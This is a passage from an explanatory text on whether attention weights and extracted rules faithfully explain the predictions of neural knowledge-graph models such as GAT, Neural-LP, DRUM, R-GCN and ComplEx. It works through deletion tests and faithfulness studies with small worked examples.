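The network multiplies the message from Anna's internship by 0.69, but it might give google nearly the same score without the internship. Removing the internship and measuring the change in score would test this. Researchers first argued about such tests for models of text, in which attention weights apply to words instead of triples.

### The dispute over text models

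In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that words' attention weights were often uncorrelated with their gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in a word's vector would affect the output. They also found that very different attention weights could produce equivalent predictions. They concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

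Different attention weights can give the same output. Suppose a film review contains the words "brilliant" and "moving", and either word alone would give the review a score of 2. The weighted average is 2 whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. A reader might conclude from the first pair that "brilliant" decided the score, and from the second that "moving" did.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to the way Jain and Wallace had found the alternative weights. They had shuffled the weights, or searched for new ones, separately for each text, bypassing the part of the network that computes them. The film reviews in one dataset average 179 words, so there are about 179 weights to adjust and only one output to match. Finding such weights doesn't show that any trained network would compute them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a useful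 explanation need not be the only possible one. They proposed four other tests:

| Test | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Give all words equal weight | Accuracy fell clearly for diagnosing diabetes from hospital records, but hardly at all for sorting news | Does the model need attention for this task? |
| Train the model eight times from different random starts | The weights were stable for short film reviews, but not for patients without diabetes | How much do weights vary by chance? |
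| Give the weights to a simpler model that reads each word in isolation | The simpler model did better than with equal weights | Do the weights contain useful information about the words? |
| Train a second model to make the same predictions with different weights | This worked to some extent on all four datasets tested | Can a whole model, and not just one altered text, support different weights? |

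Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news tasks after the first test, reasoning that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". In the third test, the simpler model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) for diabetes was 0.40 with equal weights and 0.75 with the original model's weights. The original model's weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the diagnosis. But this doesn't prove that that model relied on those words, because a word can be useful for a task without a particular model using it.

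The simpler model mostly performed poorly with the weights from the fourth test, scoring an F1 of 0.50 for diabetes, although for anaemia it did as well as with the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary training learns something meaningful. They also concede that anyone who treats attention as the one faithful account of a prediction should worry that alternative weights exist.

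Deleting words tests their influence more directly. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which Serrano and Smith removed words and observed how soon the model's decision changed. Ranking words by attention weight combined with its gradient identified the important ones better than ranking by weight alone, probably because the gradient reflects what the network does after applying the weight.

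### What it means to remove a triple

Graph networks make such tests harder to interpret. A triple can enter the computation in several layers, its effect depends on its vector as well as its weight, and a decoder then transforms the result. It is also unclear what removing a triple should mean, as the earlier example of Anna's two triples shows. Her internship has a weight of 0.69 and her studies have 0.31. If a researcher deletes the internship from the graph, softmax gives her studies the full weight of 1. If the researcher only sets the internship's message to zero, her studies keep their weight of 0.31. The weighted sum for anna then looks like this:

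| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Both triples present | 1.24 | −0.29 |
| Internship deleted from the graph | 2.00 | −1.60 |
| Internship's message set to zero | 0.62 | −0.50 |

The first number rises in one test and falls in the other. If the decoder gave high scores for a high first number, one test would show that the internship had lowered google's score and the other that it had raised it. Deleting the triple shows what the network would compute if the graph lacked it, while setting the message to zero shows what the triple's message contributed with everything else unchanged.

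Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, measured how much it matters whether links are deleted or their messages are silenced. They used a gradient-based method to rank the links in each graph, once for deletion and once for silencing, and then tested both rankings with both methods of removal. They tested 11 combinations of dataset and network, three of which used GATv2. In 10 of the 11, how the two rankings compared depended on the removal method used in the test. In nine, each ranking did better when tested with the method it was built for. The choice made no difference for networks that add up messages without weights, as expected mathematically.

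These networks classify whole graphs, such as molecules, and the rankings did not come from attention weights. But the problem applies to any network that uses softmax attention. A report that attention "passed a deletion test" is incomplete unless it describes how the researchers removed the links.

RED-GNN partly avoids the problem because its weights don't have to add up to 1, but deleting a triple can still change the vectors that later layers use to compute their weights.

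### Following the weights through the layers

Shin and colleagues argue that attention weights are informative if processed correctly. Their method, GATT, multiplies the weights along each route to an entity and adds up the products. They compared it with the usual average over layers and with random scores on seven graphs, such as citation networks, where the task was to classify individual points. For each graph, they picked 100 points at random and weakened every link that could affect them, one link at a time. They then checked whether the links with high scores changed the model's confidence most.

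The table shows the lowest and highest correlations across the seven graphs for networks with two or three layers. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Network | GATT | Average of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0.05 to 0.37 |
| GATv2 | 0.03 to 0.27 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

The same GAT attention weights look almost uninformative when averaged but very informative when multiplied along routes, so a poor result for averaged weights is not enough to dismiss attention. But for GATv2, even GATT's correlations were weak. GATT was better at identifying the links that could change GATv2's predicted class, and it did this very well on the citation networks. Shin and colleagues conclude that attention-based graph networks are "highly explainable", which fits their results for GAT much better than those for GATv2. They leave a systematic study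 of different attention designs to later work.

How they weakened a link also affects the results. They set its raw score to 0 before softmax instead of deleting the link, because a network can behave unpredictably on graphs unlike those it was trained on. For Anna's internship, this would lower the raw score from 1.2 to 0 and the weight from 0.69 to 0.40, so the internship would still contribute a good deal.

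Setting a negative raw score to 0 strengthens the link. In the earlier example, Carla's internship has a raw score of −0.16, so setting it to 0 would raise the link's weight from 0.54 to 0.58. The test also favours attention somewhat, because links with large weights can usually lose more weight. This cannot fully explain GAT's high correlations, because GATv2 did badly on the same test.

Some of GATT's success may come from the shape of the graph. A distant link usually affects a point less than a nearby one, and multiplying weights along a route gives distant links low scores even if all the weights are equal. Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test could be adapted to measure how much the learned weights add, by comparing GATT's results with those from the same formula using equal weights. Random scores are a much weaker comparison because they ignore distance.

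Shin and colleagues also used artificial graphs for which they knew the right explanation. In one, an infection spreads along links, and the explanation is the path from an infected point to the point in question. They measured how often a link on the path scored higher than a link off it; random scores would get about 0.5. For GAT, GATT reached 0.998 and the average 0.879. For GATv2, GATT reached 0.863 and the average 0.472. This test assumes that the network solves the task by following the path, which is plausible for an accurate network but not certain.

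*Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026) applies a graph attention network to regions of pictures and tests the raw attention weights by removing regions. The network's confidence fell faster when the regions with the highest weights were removed first than when regions were removed at random, and it fell more slowly when those with the lowest weights were removed first. The weights were therefore informative on average, but this doesn't show that they rank the regions of any one picture correctly.

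### Replacing the neighbours with random ones

None of these experiments involved link prediction in knowledge graphs. Two 2022 studies of link prediction in these graphs examined the more basic question of whether graph networks need the true graph at all.

Li, Shomer and colleagues (2022), in *Are Message Passing Neural Networks Really Helpful for Knowledge Graph Completion?*, tested KBGAT, the model behind Anna's weights. They corrected a leak of test data that had inflated its published results. They also changed its decoder and trained the encoder and decoder together, which made the model much more accurate than training them separately. They then replaced the links that the attention layers used with the same number of random links, while still training the model to score the true triples highly. On FB15k-237, the right answer was among the first ten for 53.1% of queries with the true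 links and 53.7% with the random ones. Removing message passing also made little difference on the three graphs they tried.

In such a model, the attention layers might combine Anna's vector with those of a river and a football club. The model would still compute weights for these links, and a developer could present the weights as explanations. But nobody would accept them as reasons for predicting that Anna works for Google.

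Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Graph Convolutional Networks in Knowledge Graph Completion* (a different team from the one that studied the online retailer), found the same for three graph networks without attention. They gave each network random neighbours, and then no neighbours at all. The table shows the MRR for some of their combinations of network and decoder:

| Network, decoder and graph | True neighbours | Random neighbours | No neighbours |
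|---|---|---|---|
| RGCN, DistMult, FB15k-237 | 0.332 | 0.331 | 0.332 |
| WGCN, ConvE, FB15k-237 | 0.340 | 0.354 | 0.355 |
| CompGCN, ConvE, FB15k-237 | 0.353 | 0.351 | 0.352 |
| CompGCN, ConvE, WN18RR | 0.469 | 0.467 | 0.465 |

In these experiments, each network could still use an entity's own vector. When networks could not use this vector, random neighbours were usually still good enough on FB15k-237 if they came from a large set of entities. When Zhang and colleagues drew them from a small set, many entities got similar neighbours and the MRR dropped sharply. The random neighbours seem to have helped the network tell entities apart without giving it any facts about them. On WN18RR, where an entity has only about two neighbours on average, networks did worse without the entity's own vector.

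The stored facts can still matter to these models, because they also enter through training. To raise the score of internAt(anna, google), the optimiser adjusts anna's vector in a way that depends on google's. Zhang and colleagues show mathematically that repeating this for all of Anna's triples works much like a layer of message passing. Her vector can therefore reflect her internship before the attention layers use it. The internship would then affect the prediction by a route that has no attention weight, and removing it from the attention layers would leave that effect in place. Removing it from the training data as well would require retraining the model, as some post hoc methods do.

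Both studies trained new models on the altered graphs, so they show that such models can be accurate without the true neighbours. A model trained with the true neighbours might still use them, and only a test on that model would show whether Anna's internship mattered to its prediction. But the results undermine a common argument for attention, that the weights must be meaningful because the model predicts well.

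They also don't apply to RED-GNN, because both studies left out models that follow paths. RED-GNN has no starting vectors for entities, so its score for google has to come from the triples on the routes from anna to google. It therefore depends on the graph much more directly than KBGAT does. This doesn't show that the triples with weights of at least 0.5 are the ones that matter. One could test that by keeping only those triples and checking whether google's score stays the same.

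Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah (2025), in *RAW-Explainer*, describe two obstacles to such tests on knowledge graphs. Researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate explanations, and a handful of triples differs so much from the full graph that the network's output on it may be unreliable. Kubo and colleagues therefore train a second network on graphs with many triples missing, especially triples far from the query, and use it to evaluate candidate explanations while their program learns to find them. For the final evaluation, they give the selected triples to the original network.

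They aim to preserve the true answer, not the one the network gave. If a network wrongly answered contains(?, Darwin) with New South Wales, the best explanation by this standard would support Australia. That may help someone who wants the facts, but it doesn't explain the network's mistake.

Any such test should include random triples for comparison. In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2022) measured how much a graph network's output changed when the network used only the links or features in an explanation, on both the original input and slightly altered versions of it. On this measure of faithfulness, randomly chosen links did as well as established explanation methods, and sometimes better.

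### Removing the evidence for a rule

The same deletion test is easy to apply to a rule-based model. Three rules predict worksFor(anna, google), using five stored triples. The table shows the score after deleting each triple separately, with the rules and their confidences unchanged:

| Deleted triple | Maximum | Noisy-or |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| internAt(anna, google) | 0.44 | 0.67 |
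| studentAt(anna, uni) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| locatedIn(uni, city) | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| locatedIn(google, city) | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| cooperatesWith(uni, google) | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Although the internship rule has the highest confidence, deleting Anna's studies lowers the noisy-or score slightly more than deleting her internship, because two weaker rules depend on her studies. An explanation that showed only the strongest rule would leave this out, but anyone with the full trace can calculate it without running the model again.

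Deleting both the internship and the studies breaks all three rules, so no rule predicts google and it disappears from the ranking. More generally, removing at least one triple from every grounding of every predicting rule always removes the prediction. If someone instead deletes everything except the five triples, the score stays at 0.88 under noisy-or. The small graph causes no difficulty, because the search for groundings works the same way on five triples as on five million.

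These results follow from how the model defines a prediction, so an experiment could only reveal errors in the software. They also require deleting the full trace, since deleting only the internship leaves google in the ranking. Rules with an empty body are an exception because they have no triples to delete.

The calculation also assumes that the rules are not relearned after the deletion. In the invented graph used earlier to explain confidence, Anna's internship counted against the internship rule because the graph recorded no job for her at Google. Deleting the internship and relearning the rules would raise the rule's confidence from 3/6 to 3/5. The rule would no longer apply to Anna, but other interns' scores would change.

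The dense aggregator combines rules through a transformer. With it, google would still disappear if all three rules failed, but finding the effect of removing just one would require rerunning the transformer on the other two.

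## Whether rules read off a neural model match its predictions

Some neural models attach attention weights to relations instead of individual triples, and a program can turn the combinations with the most weight into rules. These look like AnyBURL's rules, but AnyBURL's rules are themselves the model. Here a neural network still makes the predictions, so the rules explain them only if both give the same results. (Other methods ignore a model's weights and fit rules to its predictions from outside.)

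### How Neural-LP adds up paths

Neural-LP (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017) learns weights for chains of relations. To find people who work for Google, it starts with a vector with a 1 for google and a 0 for every other entity. Each relation has an adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for every entity and a 1 wherever the graph has a triple linking two entities by that relation. Multiplying the vector by the matrix for cooperatesWith gives a 1 to every entity that cooperates with Google.

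At each step, the model multiplies by the matrices of all relations, scales each result by that relation's attention weight and adds up the results. Suppose the weight of cooperatesWith is 0.6 in the first step and the weight of studentAt is 0.5 in the second. Anna studied at one university that cooperates with Google. Omar studied there too, and also at a second university that cooperates with Google. Leaving out all other triples, such as Anna's internship, the model computes:

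- each university after the first step: 0.6
- Anna after the second step: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3
- Omar after the second step: 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6

If the model predicts every triple that scores above 0.5, it predicts that Omar works for Google but not that Anna does.

Each queried relation has its own weights, so those for worksFor can differ from those for speaks. The model also learns how much each step draws on the results of earlier steps, so it can use chains of different lengths. The example sets these additional weights to 1.

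### Too many rules or too few

To extract rules, a program multiplies the weights along each chain and keeps the chain if the product is above an extraction threshold. The chain in the example has a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and gives this rule:

- worksFor(X, Y) ← studentAt(X, A), cooperatesWith(A, Y)

The 0.3 measures how much one match of the rule adds to the model's score, not the rule's confidence, which is how often the rule is right.

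In 2022, Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, examined whether such rules match the model. They call a set of rules sound if it derives only triples that the model predicts, and complete if it derives all of them. Both must hold for every possible graph, not just the training graph. (Neither property has anything to do with whether the predictions are true.) The example fails one test or the other, depending on the extraction threshold:

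| | worksFor(anna, google) | worksFor(omar, google) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural-LP | Not predicted | Predicted |
| Rules extracted at 0.2 | Derived | Derived |
| Rules extracted at 0.5 | Not derived | Not derived |

At 0.2, the program keeps the rule, which wrongly derives Anna's job, so the rules are unsound. At 0.5, it discards the rule and no remaining rule explains Omar's job, so the rules are incomplete.

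Tena Cucala and colleagues proved that the rules are sound whenever the extraction threshold is at least as high as the prediction threshold. One match of any extracted rule is then enough to trigger the prediction, and other matches can only raise the score because the weights are never negative. An extraction threshold of 0 would make the rules complete, because it keeps every chain that can add to a score, but the rules could derive far more than the model predicts. For some models, no threshold gives rules that are both sound and complete, because the model adds contributions together while each rule applies separately.

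Some of these sums are easy to express as rules. If one chain has a weight of 0.3 and another has 0.25, the model predicts a triple that matches both, and a longer rule could require both chains. Counting the matches of a single chain is harder to express. A rule for Omar could require a university A and a university B that both cooperate with Google, but standard rules allow A and B to be the same entity, so Anna's one university would satisfy both conditions. Tena Cucala and colleagues used this argument to prove that, for some Neural-LP models, no set of standard rules is both sound and complete.

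They also measured how many of the model's predictions the rules miss in practice, using 12 benchmarks taken from three larger graphs. They trained models with chains of up to three triples and set the extraction threshold equal to the prediction threshold, which guarantees sound rules. On the benchmarks from FB15k-237 and NELL-995, a graph of general knowledge, the rules often recovered less than 3% of the model's predictions. On those from WN18RR, they typically recovered between 5% and 30%. With both thresholds at 0.5, the rules recovered no predictions on any benchmark.

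This is partly because a chain's weight in these models is the product of seven numbers, most of them below 0.5. Seven factors of 0.5 multiply to about 0.008. The model can still reach a much higher score by adding up many chains and matches, but few chains exceed the threshold on their own, so a user who looked up a prediction would usually find no rule for it.

### Taking the maximum

Tena Cucala and colleagues propose fixing this by replacing every sum in the model with a maximum. Anna and Omar then both score 0.3, because a second university adds nothing. A prediction always depends on one match of one chain, so extracting rules at the prediction threshold gives exactly the rules that the model follows. This is much like choosing maximum aggregation over noisy-or in a rule-based model, but here the choice also determines whether the rules are faithful to the model.

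Surprisingly, the F1 score was higher with the maximum on 11 of the 12 benchmarks, and the share of correct classifications was higher on nine. Training took about as long as before. On one WN18RR benchmark, the share of correct classifications fell from 46% to 17% because the new model made far more wrong predictions. But the original model was hardly useful there either, because it found only 0.3% of the true triples.

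The best prediction thresholds for the new models were typically around 0.00001, so a chain needs very little weight to become a rule. A complete set of rules may therefore be far too long to read.

### Rules that count

DRUM (Sadeghian and colleagues, 2019) is similar to Neural-LP, but it adds up the results of several sets of weights used side by side and can also follow triples backwards. In *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) showed that the usual way of extracting DRUM's rules has the same faults. On 12 benchmarks, the extracted rules recovered less than 7% of the predictions.

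A rule extracted from a model can misrepresent how the model makes its predictions. For example, a model that suggests diagnoses might predict only flu for Alice, who has a fever and has been in contact with Bob, who has flu. Fever can also indicate tuberculosis, so an extracted rule that people have every disease their symptoms indicate would predict both diseases. A doctor who read this rule would think that the model ignores contacts, although it predicts flu alone because of Alice's contact with Bob.

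Wang and colleagues get faithful rules from DRUM by allowing conditions that two entities must be different. In Omar's case, the rule would be:

- worksFor(X, Y) ← studentAt(X, A), cooperatesWith(A, Y), studentAt(X, B), cooperatesWith(B, Y), A ≠ B

This derives Omar's job but not Anna's. AnyBURL's object identity would have the same effect.

To find all such rules, the program first calculates how many matches of each chain would exceed the prediction threshold on their own. With a weight of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, two matches are enough, so the program doesn't need to consider more. It then checks every combination of chains and numbers of matches, and writes a rule for each one whose total weight exceeds the threshold. Wang and colleagues proved that the resulting rules are sound and complete.

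The number of combinations is usually enormous. WN18RR has 11 relations, and DRUM can follow each in both directions, so there are 506 chains of one or two triples. Even if no chain needed more than two matches, the program would have more than 10²³⁷ combinations to check.

Wang and colleagues therefore also offer a method for a single, fixed graph. For each triple that the model predicts, it finds every kind of chain connecting the two entities and puts them all in one rule, with the number of matches where it matters. The rules reproduce all the model's predictions on that graph and are sound on any other, but if new triples are added, the model may make predictions that the rules don't cover. Extraction took less than three minutes on each benchmark. The rules can be very long, though, because they include chains that contribute almost nothing to the score, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge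 that this can make them hard to interpret.

The alternative is to restrict the model. One version of DRUM takes the maximum within each set of weights but still adds up the results of the different sets. Another takes the maximum everywhere, and a program can then efficiently extract a faithful set of simple chain rules. The table shows F1 scores on four of the 13 benchmarks they used to compare the models:

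| Benchmark | Original DRUM | Maximum within each set | Maximum everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, version 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| NELL-995, version 1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| WN18RR, version 2 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Family | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Making the rules match the predictions can leave the model as useful as before or remove most of its usefulness. The version that uses the maximum everywhere can't combine two pieces of evidence about the same pair, as in a rule that people are citizens of a country if they were born there and live there. The intermediate version can, but the time needed to extract all its rules grows exponentially with the size of the model. On the Family benchmark, many of the intermediate version's most heavily weighted additional rules were irrelevant.

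A rule can be perfectly faithful to a model and still be wrong about the world. For the version with the maximum everywhere, one of the top ten rules on the Family benchmark was nephew(X, Y) ← nephew(X, A), brother(A, Y). It implies that your brother's nephew is your nephew, but he could instead be your son. The rule is faithful because the model makes the same mistake.

### Graph networks with no sound rules

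Neural-LP and DRUM compute with chains that resemble rules. Graph neural networks instead combine messages from many neighbours into one vector, using weights that can be negative, so adding a triple to the graph can make a prediction disappear. This cannot happen with the standard rules in this section, because a rule that applies still applies after facts are added.

Suppose a network adds 2 to the score of worksFor(X, Y) if X was an intern at Y, and subtracts 0.1 for each of X's friends. It predicts the triple if the score is at least 0.5. Someone with an internship and no friends scores 2, but someone with an internship and 16 friends scores 0.4, so the rule that interns work for the company is unsound for this network. Adding conditions to the rule doesn't help, because a graph can satisfy them all and still contain enough friends of X to prevent the prediction.

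Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, tested R-GCN, a widely used graph network with separate weights for each relation. For every relation the network can predict, they searched for a pattern of additional triples that could lower the score without limit. If such a pattern exists, no rule for that relation is sound. They found one for every relation in every R-GCN they trained in the standard way, so none of these networks had any sound rules.

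Some of the training data was generated from very simple rules, such as one relation always implying another. On one of these datasets, R-GCN classified 99.66% of the test triples correctly but still had no sound rules. High accuracy on test data therefore doesn't show that a network has learned the rule behind the data in a form that holds for every graph.

That last condition is very strict, because the graph that disproves a rule may contain a huge number of neighbours in an arrangement that never occurs in practice. A rule could therefore describe the network well on realistic graphs and still count as unsound. Morris and colleagues suggest looser definitions of soundness as future work. They tested a version of R-GCN that sums messages instead of averaging them and has no separate scoring function, so the result doesn't cover every version of R-GCN.

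They then trained the same network while setting every negative weight to zero after each update. Adding triples to the graph can then no longer lower a score, which makes a rule easy to test. To test the internship rule, a program gives the network a graph containing only internAt(a, b). If the network predicts worksFor(a, b), it will also predict it in any larger graph that contains the internship. The program repeats the test with a and b as the same entity, because the rule allows that too. If the network passes both tests, the rule is sound.

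On the dataset where R-GCN had reached 99.66%, the restricted network reached 99.67%, and 98% of the rules used to create the data were sound for it. But it did badly when the data also contained patterns with exceptions, for example that interns get jobs at a company unless another company owns it. A network without negative weights can't learn to withdraw a prediction. Morris and colleagues also tried a compromise, removing small weights until more than a given share of the relations behaved like rules. The table gives the results on a dataset that mixes both kinds of pattern:

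| Network | Accuracy | Relations with provably no sound rule | Rules without exceptions that are sound for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 89.0% | 100% | 0% |
| More than 0% of relations behave like rules | 79.5% | 91% | 0% |
| More than 25% | 71.1% | 73% | 8% |
| More than 50% | 69.6% | 45% | 30% |
| No negative weights | 66.9% | 0% | 52% |

The network with no negative weights is the easiest to explain and the least accurate, because it does not account for exceptions in the data.

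### Adding a scoring function

Many graph networks for link prediction pass their vectors to a scoring function such as DistMult. In *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025) extended the test for sound rules to such models. The extended test requires that the score never decrease when numbers in the entities' vectors increase. DistMult and RESCAL meet this requirement if their parameters are not negative, but TransE can't meet it because it subtracts one entity's vector from the other's.

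If the network also takes the maximum over neighbours instead of adding them up, a finite set of rules matches it exactly. In principle, a program could find these rules by testing every candidate. The form of the rules reveals a serious limitation. The network builds anna's vector and google's vector separately, so a rule can describe what surrounds Anna and what surrounds Google, but not an entity that connects them. Suppose this rule is sound:

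- worksFor(X, Y) ← studentAt(X, A), cooperatesWith(A, Y)

Then the network must also follow a looser rule, such as this one:

- worksFor(X, Y) ← studentAt(X, A), cooperatesWith(B, Y)

According to the looser rule, anyone who studied anywhere works for any company that cooperates with anyone. A user who saw only the first rule would reasonably assume that the shared university mattered. Both rules are sound, so soundness alone doesn't prevent this misunderstanding.

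The scoring function can also produce absurd rules. DistMult gives a link the same score whichever entity is the subject, so a sound rule that interns work for their company is accompanied by a rule that the company works for its interns.

Morris and colleagues report that the restrictions rarely harm performance and sometimes improve it. With RESCAL on a benchmark from FB15k-237, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 91.0%. However, the unrestricted model had labelled almost everything as true, which suggests a badly chosen threshold. A measure on the validation data that doesn't depend on a single threshold fell from 0.96 to 0.61. Morris and colleagues think the unrestricted models may have overfitted, but the gain in accuracy is not clear evidence that the restricted model ranks triples better.

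A large number of sound rules isn't necessarily a good sign, because every rule is sound for a model that predicts every triple. On a NELL-995 benchmark, a model with a scoring function called NAM had 970 sound rules with one body triple, out of 980 possible. It found every true triple in the test, but barely half of the triples it predicted were true.

### Averages and absurd rules

Some graph networks average the messages from an entity's neighbours, which creates exceptions to rules even if no weight is negative. For instance, a network might predict that someone speaks English if at least half of their friends do. One English-speaking friend is then enough for a person with two friends, but not for a person with ten.

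*Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) proves that very few rules can be sound for these networks. If it were a sound rule that anyone with three English-speaking friends speaks English, the network would have to predict this even for someone who also has a million friends who don't. The three friends make almost no difference to the average over all of that person's friends, so the network must also make the prediction for anyone with at least one friend. More generally, the sound rules without exceptions all reduce to rules about an entity's own properties and whether it has any neighbours of a certain kind.

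For link prediction, Morris and Horrocks represent each pair of entities as a point in a new graph. The sound rules then reduce to ones in which every triple has the same subject and the same object, as in worksFor(X, Y) ← internAt(X, Y). Even the simple rule that a relation is symmetric therefore cannot be sound unless the network follows a broader rule. On a dataset built from symmetric relations, the networks classified every test triple correctly but had an average of only 0.4 sound rules each. On the same kind of data, all the symmetry rules were sound for networks that added up messages.

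Some of the sound rules that Morris and Horrocks did find were absurd. On LUBM, a dataset about universities, the networks had on average two sound rules with an empty body. One was:

- publication(X) ←

Taken literally, a rule with an empty body and the head "x is a publication" means that everything is a publication, including professors and departments. On a benchmark from FB15k-237, there were 29 empty-body rules on average. AnyBURL uses its empty-body rules only for queries that presuppose an answer, but these networks have no such limit.

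Morris and Horrocks trace the rule to a peculiarity of LUBM, in which no triples point to publications, so the network had to recognise publications without any messages from neighbours. It could do so by giving every entity a high initial score for being a publication, but without negative weights it could not then lower the score for entities that were not publications. The restriction to non-negative weights, which made it possible to find the rule, may therefore also have helped to cause it. The networks still classified 91.5% of the test cases correctly, against 97.1% without the restriction, and nobody could have detected the problem from that accuracy alone.

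Morris and Horrocks also give a method that produces a sound rule for any single prediction. The rule describes everything within reach of the network's layers, including how many neighbours of each kind the entity has. On LUBM, these rules had 25 conditions on average. Trying simpler rules first reduced the average to 11. One of the short rules was that research assistants are graduate students, which makes sense. The long rules are guaranteed to be sound, but a rule that lists an entity's entire surroundings applies to few other entities and doesn't show which conditions mattered.

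### ANDRE's attention as logic

*ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) uses attention differently, to imitate the logical operations "and" and "or". The model receives a list of possible conditions, each with a value from 0 to 1. For each condition in a rule, it learns three probabilities that determine whether to include it, include its opposite or leave it out.

The model combines the conditions with "and" by taking a weighted average in which attention gives the most weight to the lowest values. Suppose two conditions have values of 0.9 and 0.2. If the weighting is tilted mildly towards low values, the attention weights might be 0.2 and 0.8, which gives 0.34. If it is tilted strongly, the result is almost exactly 0.2, the minimum. For "or", attention gives the most weight to the highest values. The attention weights are thus part of the logic and don't need to be interpreted as measures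 of importance. After training, a program reads the rules from the learned probabilities.

Sharifi and colleagues report that the extracted rules were fully accurate on ten standard tasks, such as finding grandparents from facts about mothers and fathers. In experiments with deliberately wrong labels, the model recovered 9 of 14 correct rules. Replacing attention with multiplication lowered average accuracy on artificial data from 92% to 76%.

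These results show how often the extracted rules match the right answers, not how often they match the network's predictions. If a network has learned something wrong, a faithful rule should be wrong in the same way. Sharifi and colleagues acknowledge that extraction depends on thresholds and may be sensitive in borderline cases.

Suppose the model includes a condition with probability 0.55 and leaves it out with probability 0.45. If the condition is false, the model's formula still gives it a value of 0.45. The next stage of the network might treat any value above 0.4 as true and so accept the false condition. A rule that listed the condition as necessary would be incomplete, because it would miss the resulting prediction. Training pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, which makes such cases less likely but not impossible.

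If a problem is small, a program could run the network and the extracted rules on every possible input and list all disagreements. Nine true-or-false conditions, for example, have only 512 combinations. With values between 0 and 1, which ANDRE was designed to handle, there are infinitely many combinations, so agreement on a sample would not guarantee agreement on the rest.

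## How rules are used to explain embedding models

ComplEx can predict worksFor(anna, google) without applying any rule, because it only multiplies vectors. A developer can still run AnyBURL on the same graph, find the rule that people work for the companies where they interned, and show it as the explanation. In a rule-based model, that rule would have produced the score. For ComplEx, the rule is only a hypothesis that Anna's internship, together with many similar cases in the training data, gave google its high score. The rule's confidence can't confirm this, because it is calculated from the graph and doesn't measure what ComplEx learned. Unlike rules decoded from a model's own weights, rules found this way may be based on the graph alone.

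The main test of an explanation is to delete the triples it cites, retrain the model and measure how far the predicted answer falls in the ranking. Retraining is necessary because any effect of those triples is already in the trained vectors.

### Deleting one triple

Betz, who developed this method with Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt in 2022, took the idea from adversarial attacks, in which someone tries to damage a model by changing its training data as little as possible. If an attacker can find the one triple whose removal does the most harm to a prediction, that triple also helps explain the prediction. The method has three steps:

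1. Run AnyBURL for 100 seconds, keeping only rules with one or two body triples.
2. Among the rules that predict the triple in question, choose the one with the highest confidence.
3. Delete the stored triple that made the rule apply, or one of the two at random.

None of these steps uses the embedding model, so ComplEx and ConvE get the same explanation for the same prediction. Competing methods use the model, for example by searching for training triples with similar vectors.

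For the test, Betz picked 100 triples that the model ranked first in both directions, deleted one training triple for each, and retrained the model once. The table shows the average MRR over five such experiments. The MRR was 1 before the deletions, so a lower number means the deleted triples mattered more.

| Graph and model | Nothing deleted | Random triple nearby | Triple chosen by rule | Best competing method |
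|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, ComplEx | 0.981 | 0.890 | 0.278 | 0.272 |
| WN18RR, ConvE | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.175 | 0.174 |
| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 0.853 | 0.873 | 0.817 | 0.814 |
| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.821 | 0.818 | 0.775 | 0.777 |

On WN18RR, the rules identified triples that the models depended on heavily, about as well as methods with full access to the model. Most of this success comes from cases where the model predicts the reverse of a triple in the graph, such as when the graph states that "break" is a related form of "breakable". Deleting triples chosen using only one-triple rules of this general kind still lowered ComplEx's MRR to 0.289, but with only two-triple chains it stayed at 0.980. This is consistent with Betz's earlier suspicion that embedding models cannot express longer patterns. But deleting part of a chain usually leaves the reverse triple in place, and that triple alone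 may be enough to support the prediction, so the chain could have had an influence that the test didn't detect.

On FB15k-237, the rules barely did better than chance. Betz attributes this to overlapping evidence, such as the several triples that support Miyuki Sawashiro's Japanese nationality. Deleting up to 20 triples chosen by the rules per prediction had a much larger effect than deleting random ones, but a smaller effect than a single deletion on WN18RR.

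### Other reasons for a fall in rank

Retraining ComplEx on FB15k-237 without deleting any triples lowered its MRR from 1 to 0.853. The rule-based deletions lowered it to 0.817, so four fifths of that drop would have happened without them. This is partly because the test uses only triples that the first model ranked perfectly. Some of those ranks were due to chance, and a second training run doesn't reproduce them.

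*Link Prediction or Perdition* (Méroué, Gandon and Monnin, 2026) found that models trained with different random seeds gave very different top candidates even when their overall MRR was nearly the same. Changing one source of randomness, such as the starting vectors or the order of the training triples, caused about as much instability as changing all of them, so fixing the starting vectors alone is not enough to make two training runs comparable.

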